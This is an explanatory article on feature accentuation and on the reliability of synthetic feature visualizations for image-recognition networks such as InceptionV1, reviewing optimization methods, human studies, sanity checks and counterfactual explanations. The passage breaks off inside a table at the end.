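# Feature Accentuation (2024) and the reliability of synthetic feature visualizations

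## Why images synthesized from noise came to be doubted

Feature accentuation is a method for explaining what an image-recognition network responds to in a photograph. Hamblin, Fel, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez introduced it in *Feature Accentuation* (2024). The method starts from the photograph and exaggerates whatever in it excites a chosen part of the network, so that a person can judge from the altered picture what the network picked up. Earlier methods of the same family built their pictures from random noise. Such a picture shows what one part of a network responds to in general, so it cannot explain why that part responded to a particular photograph. The paper's main aim is to provide that explanation. It was also motivated by evidence, which had built up by 2023, that pictures made from noise can mislead the people who look at them.

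The paper's running example is a photograph of an iguana, which Hamblin and colleagues show to InceptionV1. This network, also known as GoogLeNet, has about 6.8 million adjustable weights, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A unit is one neuron or one channel of a layer (a channel applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the image), and its activation is the number it outputs. InceptionV1 has roughly seven thousand units. Those in early layers tend to respond to stripes, colors and textures, and those in later layers to objects and their parts. Finally, the network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called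 softmax turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities.

Researchers often want to study combinations of units as well. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A feature, here, is a direction in that space. An image x activates the feature v by fᵥ(x) = fₗ(x) · v, where fₗ(x) is the list of activations in layer l. The dot product multiplies each activation by the matching component of v and adds the results. The simplest feature is a single unit, which is a direction along one axis.

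The iguana photograph raises several class logits in InceptionV1 at once. What in the picture raises each of them?

### Heatmaps and class images

An attribution map is a heatmap of the image regions that influenced an activation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed one with a single backward pass through a network, calculating how much a class's logit would change if each pixel's value changed slightly and drawing the size of that change as brightness. Other methods cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. All of these methods show where the influence comes from, but not what the network responded to there. A map for the iguana may highlight the animal's head, but the cause could be the scales, the color or the outline, and two different logits may depend on different things in the same patch.

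In the same 2013 paper, Simonyan and colleagues also used the opposite technique, holding the network's weights fixed and changing the image until the logit for a class was high. This gave them a picture of the class as the network had learned it, which they noted "is not specific to any particular image". Researchers now call such pictures feature visualizations, meaning images optimized, usually from noise, to activate a feature as strongly as possible. The idea goes back to Erhan and colleagues in 2009.

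### How a picture grows out of noise

The version that most later studies tested comes from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*. At its core is gradient ascent, a way of climbing towards a maximum in small steps. The procedure begins with an image of random noise. The network processes the image and yields the activation of the chosen feature. A backward pass then gives the gradient, which records for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise that activation, and by how much. The program moves all the pixels a little in the favorable direction and runs the network again on the result. One step amounts to

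xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇fᵥ(xₜ),

where xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇fᵥ is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. This is almost the procedure that trains a network, except that training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for each picture. To visualize a class they maximized its logit and not its probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to push the other classes down, and a picture made that way need not show much of the class itself.

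In this plain form, the method works poorly. The activation rises, but the image fills with fine patterns that strongly activate the network and in which a person recognizes little. Only a tiny share of the possible combinations of pixel values look like photographs. Training constrains a network's response to photographs but does little to constrain its response to other images, so an unrestricted search tends to find patterns that no camera would produce. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that a person hardly notices but that alter a network's output. The operations that shrink an image as it passes through the layers seem to be partly responsible, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the effect.

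Much of the research since has therefore gone into regularization, meaning constraints that keep the picture legible. Some methods penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image at every step, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Another approach randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that tolerate small movements keep raising the activation. The 2017 recipe rotates the image by up to five degrees and shifts it by up to 16 pixels at a time. It also adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. A stronger constraint limits the search to pictures that a second network, trained to generate realistic images, can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but a viewer can no longer tell which details came from the network under study and which from the generator.

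Researchers also search ImageNet for the photographs that activate a unit most, which is simpler than synthesizing an image. These dataset examples (real images, or crops of them, that activate a feature strongly) are easy to read. The argument for optimization is that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so a set of dog photographs cannot show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. A synthetic image does not have to include the face, so it should show which one the unit responds to.

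### One picture for every photograph

Even a faithful feature visualization gives only limited help in explaining how InceptionV1 responds to the iguana photograph. Each class logit that the photograph excites can be visualized, but *Feature Accentuation* points out that the resulting images are hard to relate to the photograph. A visualization is a global explanation, meaning that it shows what would excite the feature most, regardless of which image is being explained.

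A visualization explains less about a particular photograph when the unit responds to several unlike things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. If a puzzling photograph activates this unit, a single visualization does not reveal which of these responses is involved. They tried to address this by optimizing several pictures at once and rewarding differences among them. For another unit, the ordinary visualization showed what looked like the eyes and top of a dog's head. The more varied set suggested that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur, and the dataset examples supported this, since they included a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur. Such variety corrects a hasty reading of the unit, but it does not connect any of the pictures to the puzzling photograph.

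People often need an explanation for a single image, especially one that the network has misclassified. Hamblin and colleagues say this is why attribution maps are used far more than feature visualizations, despite what the maps leave out.

### Tests on people

The other complaint is that the pictures may not be faithful to what a unit responds to. Without regularization the method produces noise, and with it the picture depends partly on choices people made because the results looked better. A legible visualization might therefore owe much of its appearance to the regularization. For a decade, researchers judged faithfulness mostly by eye.

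In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well feature visualizations help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then had to decide which of two new photographs also activated the unit strongly. In one condition the references were feature visualizations made by the 2017 method, and in another they were dataset examples (real photographs), intended as a simple baseline. Guessing would give 50%. The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly in 82% (±4 points) of trials with synthetic references and 92% (±2 points) with dataset examples. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with dataset examples.

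A further experiment with 23 participants found an even wider gap, 72% against 91%. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and it mattered little whether the researchers chose units at random or picked ones considered easy to interpret.

The visualizations did carry information, since people without any reference images scored close to chance, but they carried less than photographs that anyone can look up. The comparison may favor photographs, because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a network is to understand how it handles natural images, which seems right for most uses. Their other caveats are more serious. They tested only one visualization method, and they chose test photographs from the two extremes of each unit's activation range to make the task as easy as possible, so 82% is closer to a ceiling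 than to a typical figure.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the special claim made for synthetic images, that they isolate causes, which the previous experiment had not addressed. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different part. The patch was placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Someone who knows what causes the unit to respond should be able to tell which copy still activates it more. The researchers recruited 323 people through an online labor platform and also took the test themselves, as experts. Each online participant saw one type of reference image or none.

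| Reference images | Correct answers (online participants) |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | about 67% |
| Dataset examples, alone, partly blurred or mixed with visualizations | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. The experts scored at most six percentage points higher than the online participants. The crude rule of choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible would have scored 63%. The patches had a fixed size and shape, and a finer intervention might have revealed differences. Still, this was the task on which synthetic images should have had an advantage, and Zimmermann and colleagues found none.

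The result also held for networks other than InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again used the task of choosing between two photographs, and collected more than 130,000 responses across nine networks. Dataset examples were more helpful than feature visualizations for every network on which they tested both. When they made the task slightly harder by using test photographs with slightly less extreme activations, accuracy with synthetic references fell close to chance.

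The raw percentages in this line of work probably overstate how much both kinds of image help people. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the choice task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should have dropped to 50%, the chance level, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other, apparently because the weakly activating references let them rule out the wrong answer. Ruling out answers this way cannot explain the whole lead of dataset examples over synthetic images, though. In one condition of the 2020 study, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and they still scored 73% with real photographs compared with 64% with synthetic images.

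### A network with false pictures

In *Don't trust your eyes*, first released in 2023, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that a visualization can be unrelated to what a network does with photographs. They altered a copy of InceptionV1 so that its visualizations showed arbitrary pictures, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such tampering requires access to the network, and the researchers think it may rarely be a realistic threat. For networks that haven't been tampered with, they added a layer-by-layer comparison of visualizations with photographs and a theorem about how little a function's maximum reveals about the rest of the function.

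Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualizations a useful tool for analyzing what happens inside a network. They advise using the pictures to explore, where a wrong idea does little harm because a later test can catch it, and not to confirm what one already believes. They also recommend always looking at dataset examples alongside them.

Researchers have continued to work on better synthetic visualizations, but doubts about them persist. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, report that established methods still produce repetitive patterns and irrelevant details on modern networks. Their method matches the distribution of activations that real images produce instead of maximizing an activation, and it did better in their user study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) again warns of "fooling" inputs that excite a unit without resembling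 any natural image. Meanwhile, common practice has moved towards showing several kinds of evidence together. For example, Colin and colleagues gave participants in their experiments a synthetic visualization of each feature, nine dataset examples, and a heatmap for each example.

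## How feature accentuation changes a photograph

Researchers were already using photographs as starting points for optimization before 2024. According to *Feature Accentuation*, this tended to fail on ordinary networks in one of two ways. Without a constraint to keep the image close to the photograph, strange shapes spread across the whole picture, as in the DeepDream images that became popular after 2015. Adding such a constraint let the activation rise without visibly changing the picture, as in an adversarial example. Feature accentuation is meant to produce a visible change that stays with the details that already activate the feature. Most of the method consists of choices about how to store the image, how to disturb it before each optimization step and how to measure its distance from the photograph.

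### The objective

The photograph from which an accentuation starts is the seed image, x₀. The method looks for an image x that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

fᵥ(τ(x)) − λ ‖fₖ(τ(x)) − fₖ(τ(x₀))‖

The first term is the feature's activation, as in ordinary feature visualization, and τ is a random transformation, in practice a crop with a little noise added. The second term penalizes differences from the seed image. The function fₖ gives the list of activations in a layer k, usually an earlier layer than the feature's own, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between two such lists. The regularization strength, λ, sets the weight of that distance. A change to the image increases the objective only if it raises the activation by more than λ times the distance it adds.

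The same formula can also weaken a feature. In *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) flipped the sign of the first term, so that the optimization removed what excites the feature and left the rest of the scene mostly unchanged.

### One step of the optimization

The program stores the image as a set of waves and begins each step by converting them into pixels. It then makes 16 randomly transformed copies. In a typical run on InceptionV1, each copy is a crop between 5% and 99% of the image's size, with random noise of about 2% of the brightness range. The program applies the same crop and noise to the seed image, then runs both versions through the network. It measures the feature's activation for the altered version and compares the two versions' activations in a fairly early layer, usually mixed3a in InceptionV1.

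This gives one value of the objective for each of the 16 pairs, and the program averages them. A backward pass computes how each stored number should change to raise the average. The Adam optimizer, which adapts the size of each adjustment to recent gradients, then makes the changes with a learning rate of 0.05. The accentuation is finished after 100 such steps. Hamblin and colleagues ran all their experiments on two consumer graphics cards and released the code as a library named Faccent.

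The two versions need the same transformations because cropping alone changes a network's activations a great deal. If the program cropped the two images differently, the penalty would mostly measure the difference in cropping.

Settings that work for noise do not necessarily work for photographs. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) built images from scratch with a learning rate of 1.0 over 256 steps. They used a different encoding and optimizer, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a higher learning rate makes sense for an image made from noise, which has no starting point worth preserving. With a photograph, a large learning rate can move the image far from the original in the first few steps, and Hamblin and colleagues found that it may never return.

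### Waves instead of pixels

A Fourier encoding represents an image as a sum of broad and fine waves running in different directions. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. Broad waves carry the large areas of light and color, and fine waves carry sharp edges, small textures and noise.

Optimizing pixels directly tends to produce the fine adversarial noise seen in unregularized feature visualization. A Fourier encoding represents the image as a sum of waves, so the program can give broad waves more weight than fine ones. The encoding can still produce any image, but an adjustment of the same size now changes broad structure more than fine detail, so the optimization arrives at different images.

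Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, fixes the Fourier magnitudes at the average for ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases, partly because people recognize objects mainly by phase. Hamblin and colleagues adapted MACO to accentuation by using the seed image's magnitudes instead. The results were better than with pixels, but slightly noisier and lower in contrast than with the ordinary Fourier encoding. They attribute this to MACO constraining the image too much, which is plausible because the seed image and the penalty already limit how much the image can change. They recommend the Fourier encoding for most purposes.

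That advice comes from older networks. The paper shows accentuations for InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, which are all convolutional and fairly small by current standards. Fel and colleagues found that Fourier-encoded visualizations fill with fine noise on larger networks such as vision transformers, no matter how many random transformations they applied. Starting from a photograph may help with this, and Hamblin and colleagues suggest that MACO may suit deeper networks better, but the paper tests neither idea on a transformer.

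### Where to measure the distance

*Feature Accentuation* uses a simple example to show a problem with penalizing pixel differences to keep an image close to a photograph. The example has two plain gray images, one very slightly lighter than the other, and a third image with stripes that alternate between the two shades. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels and the shades are 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between the plain images is then 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. The striped image differs from each plain image in half its pixels, so its distance from each is 0.02 × √5,000, or about 1.41. By this measure, the striped image is closer to each plain image than they are to each other, even though it is the only one with a pattern.

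People can easily tell the striped image from the two plain gray ones, even when the grays look identical, because human vision amplifies edges. Early layers of a network contain edge detectors that have a similar effect, and the researchers confirmed that the striped image lies far from both plain ones in these layers. A pixel penalty adds little for faint patterns that can raise the activation, so the optimization spreads them over the whole picture, including the background. If the penalty applies to early-layer activations, it is much larger for the same patterns, and the changes gather on the parts of the photograph that matter to the feature.

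Late layers cause the opposite problem. They respond similarly to many different versions of an object, which is useful for classification but means a large distortion may barely change their activations. A penalty on a late layer can therefore keep its activations close to the original's while the image fills with hallucinated detail. Hamblin and colleagues got the best results with fairly early layers. For the other four networks, they used the layer nearest a quarter of the way through. The best choice also seems to depend on which layer contains the feature, but they give no rule for that.

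### Crops and regularization strength

Crop size affects how sharp the result looks. When the program enlarges a small crop, the network processes it as a whole image, and the optimization adds detail there. Using only small crops fills the picture with tiny objects, most of them unrelated to how the network responded to the full photograph. Using only large crops gives a softer result. Mixing the full range of sizes in every step keeps most of the sharpness and suppresses the tiny objects. For a unit at one position in a layer, however, the researchers had to raise the minimum crop to 60%. The added noise is optional. A little seems to concentrate the changes in fewer places, but a lot stops the picture from changing at all.

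The regularization strength, λ, matters most. As λ approaches zero, the photograph becomes something like an ordinary feature visualization. When λ is very large, the result is indistinguishable from the seed image. Changing λ makes a visible difference only within a limited range, which the paper calls the sensitive region.

Hamblin and colleagues found a way to locate this range without looking at pictures. They run the accentuation with an extremely small λ and an extremely large one (10⁻⁶ and 10⁶ in their test) and measure the distance between each result and the seed image in the penalized layer. A useful λ gives a distance between these two extremes. They tried this with 50 random images on both InceptionV1 and VGG11, pushing each image towards the class with its second-highest logit. The useful range differed considerably between the two networks but much less from image to image,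 so a user can find λ once for a given network and layer and reuse it for other photographs.

The networks probably differ because both terms of the objective are in each network's own units. If one network's early activations are typically ten times larger than another's, the same λ penalizes the same visible change about ten times as heavily. λ has no natural starting value. The paper uses 0.1 for single units in one experiment and tries values up to 10 for class logits in another.

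The researchers still did some of this tuning by eye. To compare encodings and layers, they generated accentuations at six values of λ and kept the most natural-looking one each time. That is reasonable for comparing image quality fairly, but a natural look does not show that a picture explains the network correctly. A strong penalty can even hide a misleading cue that the network has learned. Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge that revealing such a cue may require an image that departs from the photograph, which the penalty discourages.

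### The school bus in the iguana

Accentuation can change parts of a photograph where the feature was absent, although a viewer will naturally assume it was present there. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated the classes whose logits the iguana photograph lowers most, including "school bus". The optimization altered the animal until it had bus-like details, as the objective requires. InceptionV1 had not responded to anything like a school bus in the original, but someone who saw only the result could easily conclude that it had.

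Accentuation leaves a photograph unchanged if the photograph already shows the feature as strongly as it can. Such a photograph is at a local optimum, where no small change will raise the activation further. An unrelated photograph may change a great deal, so the amount of change is a poor guide to how much of the feature was there originally.

The proposed remedy is to compute an attribution map of the original photograph and use it as a mask over the accentuation. An ordinary heatmap would not work as the mask, because programs usually scale each map by its own highest and lowest values, so every map has a brightest spot even if the feature is absent. A photograph full of bananas and one without any can have similar heatmaps for "banana".

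Hamblin and colleagues instead scale the values against those from a large set of photographs. They compute attribution maps for the same feature on all of them, pool the values and choose two percentiles, p₁ and p₂. If P₁ and P₂ are the attribution values at those percentiles, a region with value u gets the opacity

- 0 if u ≤ P₁,
- (u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁) if u lies between P₁ and P₂,
- 1 if u ≥ P₂.

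The mask hides the region completely at 0 and leaves it fully visible at 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pooled values for "school bus" have an 80th percentile of 2 and a 99th percentile of 6, and that the lowest value in each photograph is 0.

| Region | Attribution value | Scaled within its own photograph | Opacity with pooled percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a bus in a street scene | 7 | 1 | 1 |
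| Yellow taxi in the same scene | 4 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Brightest patch in the iguana photograph | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When importance is scaled separately for each photograph, the iguana's brightest patch looks as important as the side of the bus. A mask based on the pooled percentiles hides the entire iguana, including the false bus details.

The user still has to choose the percentiles, and a lower p₁ lets more doubtful regions through. The mask's quality also depends on the attribution method, which Hamblin and colleagues do not prescribe. For misclassified photographs they used Grad-CAM, a common method that produces a coarse map from a late layer's activations and gradients. For channels inside the network, they used the channel's own activation at each position. They also cite a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues that several attribution methods failed, because their maps barely changed when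 the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. A mask from such a method could hide the right region or reveal the wrong one. Even an accurate mask shows only where the feature responded, not what it responded to. If the network reacted to the outline of the iguana's head and the accentuation exaggerated the head's scales, the mask would still show them.

### Counterfactual images

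Feature accentuation has a close relative in visual counterfactual explanations. These show how a photograph would have to change for a network to assign it to another class, with a change as small and as realistic as possible. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, give the usual formula, which minimizes

L(c, f(x)) + λ d(x₀, x),

where L is small when the network f assigns the image x to the target class c with high probability, and d is a distance from the original. Apart from the sign, this has the same structure as the objective of feature accentuation. The differences are in the aim and the distance. A counterfactual has to change the network's decision, while an accentuation can target any feature, including a channel deep inside the network, and does not have to cross any threshold. Counterfactual methods also commonly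 measure distance in pixels.

Boreiko and colleagues showed why that causes trouble. With an ordinary ResNet50, their method reached high confidence in the target class without adding anything recognizable from that class. To get meaningful changes, they needed an adversarially robust network, which is trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Such a network reaches high confidence only when the picture visibly changes. This made the method useful for finding faults, such as networks having learned to associate watermarks with the Granny Smith class because of a bias in ImageNet. But robust networks are less accurate, and the one in these experiments classified only 57.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Explaining a robust network also does little to help someone understand an ordinary one.

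Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the approach to ordinary classifiers using a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images by removing noise step by step. When an ordinary classifier alone guided the diffusion, the photographs hardly changed, so the researchers added a robust network and used its gradient, adjusted where necessary to stay within a fixed angle of the gradient of the classifier under study. The resulting images are realistic, but all three networks shape them. *Back to the Feature* (2025) calls this a fundamental concern, since the edits depend on the robust network as well as on the classifier they are meant to explain. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, did without the robust network but still used a diffusion model.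 According to *FiRe* (2026), diffusion has become a major direction in this field because it reliably produces realistic images.

*Feature Accentuation*, which appeared in February 2024, claims to be the first to make high-quality counterfactuals for non-robust networks without help from another network, using only the encoding, the random transformations and the penalty. The objective contains no network except the one under study, so whatever appears in the picture comes from the photograph, that network or the general preference for broad waves and stable patterns. That preference is a much weaker influence than a model trained to generate realistic images.

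The evidence that accentuations are "high-quality" is weaker. It is mainly example pictures, and the paper does not compare accentuations with counterfactuals from other methods. Augustin and colleagues compared their counterfactuals with those from two earlier methods, using a measure of realism and a user study. Their method also scales the class and distance gradients to the same length before combining them, so one pair of settings works across images and classifiers, whereas feature accentuation needs a new λ for each network.

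Feature accentuation doesn't require a robust network, but robustness can still make a difference. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that accentuations made with a robust network controlled the activity of monkey neurons better than those made with a standard one.

### A barber shop taken for a truck

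One of the paper's main uses for the method is diagnosing mistakes. In one example, the network classifies a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. An attribution map could only point to the curtain in the shop. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated the logit for "truck", the network's wrong answer, and applied a Grad-CAM mask. In the altered picture, the folds of the curtain turn into the side of a truck. After seeing this, a viewer can easily find the resemblance in the original photograph. In another example, the network classifies an archery scene as a chainsaw. The accentuation suggests that the network mistook the arrows' orange tips for the handle and their gray shafts for the blade.

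These cases are safer to interpret than the school bus because the network had already ranked the accentuated class first for the original photograph, so there was some truck-like response to explain. Still, optimizing an image for "truck" will alter whatever parts are easiest to turn into one, and a wrinkled curtain might be easy to turn into a truck without having caused the error. One could check this directly by smoothing out the folds in the original photograph and seeing whether the "truck" logit falls. The paper does not report such a check, and its experiment with human participants concerned units in a middle layer, so the explanations of these mistakes remain plausible hypotheses.

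## Do accentuated images pass through the network as photographs do?

An accentuated image explains a photograph only if the network processes the two in much the same way. In the barber shop example, the exaggerated folds might raise the "truck" logit through units that the original curtain barely activated.

A layer-by-layer comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, which they call a sanity check, suggests that images made from noise have this problem even in networks that nobody has tampered with.

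### The sanity check

The check uses the units of the last layer because each corresponds to one class, so it is clear which photographs should excite it. If a picture made for "cat" reflects how the network recognizes cats, it should excite many of the same units in earlier layers as cat photographs do, such as units that respond to paws. Path similarity measures this as the correlation between two images' activations at each layer. Geirhos and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a layer's activations have the same order for both images and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

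Raw correlations are hard to interpret, since any two images have some activity in common. The researchers therefore rescaled them:

score = (v − d) / (p − d)

Here v is the average correlation between a class's visualizations and its photographs, p is the average between photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. A cat visualization scores 0 if it resembles cat photographs no more than a pizza photograph does, and 1 if it resembles them as much as another cat photograph does. With invented values of 0.5 for p, 0.2 for d and 0.23 for v, the score would be 0.1.

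They ran the check on InceptionV1 with 10 randomly chosen classes and 10 visualizations for each, using only photographs that the network classified correctly. Even for this subset, they computed only a sample of the correlations. They estimated that a full comparison of all 1,000 classes across 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years.

The similarity score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Low similarity in the earliest layers would matter little, because a useful picture may differ from photographs in color and fine texture. It matters more in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. The rise near the end is only weak evidence in the visualizations' favor. The optimization increases the class logit, so the activations just before it have to become more like those of the class, however the earlier layers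 produced them. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result.

Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain the visualizations' low scores. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs of the ImageNet classes on which networks are somewhat less accurate, and with NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

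### More typical than a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a new visualization method run this check, and Hamblin and colleagues did so for accentuation. They took 50 random classes and the 1,751 validation photographs from them that InceptionV1 classified correctly. They accentuated each photograph towards its own class at five regularization strengths (λ = 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10), applying the penalty at the early layer mixed3a. They measured similarity by Pearson correlation, which takes account of the sizes of the activations as well as their order. For each accentuation, they averaged its correlation with the photographs of its class, excluding its own seed image because the two would obviously correlate.

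On average, the accentuations correlated more strongly with the class photographs than the photographs did with one another. The paper calls such images "super-natural". They would score above 1 on the scale of the original check.

The result depended on λ, the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the accentuations started from photographs but drifted towards ordinary feature visualizations. A strong penalty kept similarity to photographs high in the early layers but less so in the later ones. Moderate values of λ worked best overall. The choice of layer for the penalty had only a small effect.

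The drift at λ = 0 is probably the most useful finding here, because it separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of starting with a photograph. Starting with a photograph is not enough to prevent the drift, and much of the prevention comes from the penalty. An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues also suggests that the starting photograph is not enough. They altered a ResNet-50 network so that all 512 units of one layer produced nearly identical visualizations, while its accuracy on photographs stayed the same. The visualizations were still nearly identical when the optimization started from a photograph instead of noise. The experiment did not include accentuation's penalty, so we don't know whether the penalty would have counteracted the manipulation.

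A simple model, which is not in the paper, suggests how an altered photograph can be closer to its class than a real one. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a pattern common to the class and an unrelated pattern of its own, and that the two patterns have equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If accentuation doubles the common pattern and leaves the individual one unchanged, the altered photograph's correlation with other photographs rises to 2/√10, or about 0.63. The individual pattern's share of the variance falls from a half to a fifth.

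This could be a drawback for a method meant to explain particular photographs. People often want an explanation because a photograph is unusual, and an image that follows a more typical path through the network may hide what was unusual about the original. Hamblin and colleagues found that an accentuation can score well on class similarity without staying especially close to its seed image, by using "pathways that exist in other images". Similarity to the seed image seems the more relevant measure for explaining one photograph. It rises with λ, but a higher λ also leaves less visible change to interpret.

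### How far the result can be trusted

*Feature Accentuation* concludes that accentuations drive units through the same circuits as natural images. The experiment supports something narrower.

A method that returned the seed image unchanged would score 1 on average, because every seed image was a correctly classified photograph of the target class. Leaving out each accentuation's own seed does not remove the advantage of starting from such a photograph. Visualizations made from noise lack this advantage, so the gap between the two kinds of image is weak evidence about the quality of the optimization. The fact that the accentuations still scored high after the optimization had changed them is more informative.

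The objective also accounts for part of that success. It penalizes activations in mixed3a that differ from those of a real photograph, and the check then measures closeness to real photographs, so high scores in and around mixed3a are unsurprising. Increasing the class logit has a similar effect in the last layers. The layers in between provide more independent evidence, although they too depend on the output of mixed3a.

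Görgün and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap between VITAL's objective, which matches the statistics of real activations, and the realism score used to evaluate it. They added a test with CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text. For images made from a ResNet50, CLIP's top prediction was the correct class for 67% of VITAL's images and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. This test doesn't depend on VITAL's objective, but it measures how recognizable the images are, not how the original network processes them. The path experiment for accentuation has no comparable independent measure.

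Similar activations also do not prove that the same units cause the response. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which studies heatmap methods, uses matching activations to show that a changed image follows nearly the same trajectory through the network, and a separate intervention to show that the output depends on the same internal features. For accentuation, such an intervention could be to switch off the units that produce the response to the seed image and check whether the accentuation's higher activation also disappears, which Hamblin and colleagues did not do.

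The experiment also left out the cases in which people most need an explanation. Every photograph was accentuated towards its own class, and none was misclassified. This excludes images like the barber shop accentuated towards "truck" and the iguana accentuated towards "school bus". It is unclear what a good score would mean for such images, because an iguana image that follows the typical path of a school bus is no longer being processed like the original photograph.

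Hamblin and colleagues also did not run the check on the hidden units that they later showed to people. Those accentuations raised the activation of one unit at one position in a middle layer, with λ at 0.1. This λ is lower than any nonzero value in the path experiment, but it may have been strong enough because hidden units and class logits have different scales. One could adapt the check to hidden units by comparing the accentuations with photographs that strongly activate the same unit.

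Even a broader test could not prove that a picture explains the network correctly. Geirhos and colleagues describe passing their check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualization. In their example, all cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass, but its visualization shows realistic cows on grass. This picture would pass the check, but a viewer could still wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. An accentuation might help if its visible changes were concentrated on the grass, but a high path similarity would not show whether they were.

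### Randomizing the weights

The weight-randomization test that several heatmap methods failed checks whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomized the weights layer by layer, from the output toward the input. Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. With some other methods, the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible in the heatmap long after the heatmap's signed values had stopped correlating with the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people can mistake such traces of the input for an explanation.

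*Feature Accentuation* repeats the test with the same junco photograph. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated it towards the four classes with the highest logits, using a λ of 0.1 throughout. In the trained network, the bird changed towards each target class. When they randomized some layers, it changed towards seemingly random targets, as it should if the method depends on the learned weights. As they randomized more layers, the penalty came to dominate and the photograph stopped changing.

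That last stage is hard to interpret. There may be no coherent change that would raise the randomized network's logit, or λ may no longer have been set correctly. Randomizing the layers near the output changes how strongly the logit responds to the image, but the penalty at an early layer such as mixed3a keeps its original scale until the randomization reaches that layer. If the logit's response shrinks before then, a λ of 0.1 becomes too strong. Finding a new λ for each randomized network, with the automatic procedure from the same paper, would distinguish the two explanations.

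The early stages still count in the method's favor, but they are an easy test to pass. The objective contains the network's own logit, so it would be surprising if changing the weights made no difference to the result. The evidence is also only one photograph judged by eye. An accentuation retains the whole seed image, so a viewer will see a convincing junco whatever the weights are, and only the changes to the image are informative. The choice of images can also matter, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcomes of randomization tests depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed for the purpose.

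### What a maximum leaves open

The remaining doubt is mathematical, so better optimization cannot remove it. Suppose a perfect method found the images that activate a unit most and least, along with their activations. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone with only this information could predict the unit's activation for any other image.

The trivial strategy of always guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no strategy can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. For any strategy and any network function, there is another network function with the same two images and the same two activations for which the strategy is wrong somewhere by at least half the range. They also prove that no strategy can guarantee correctly telling whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

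The proof uses pairs of simple functions, such as f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x), where x is a single number between 0 and 1.

| x | f₁(x) | f₂(x) |
|---|---|---|
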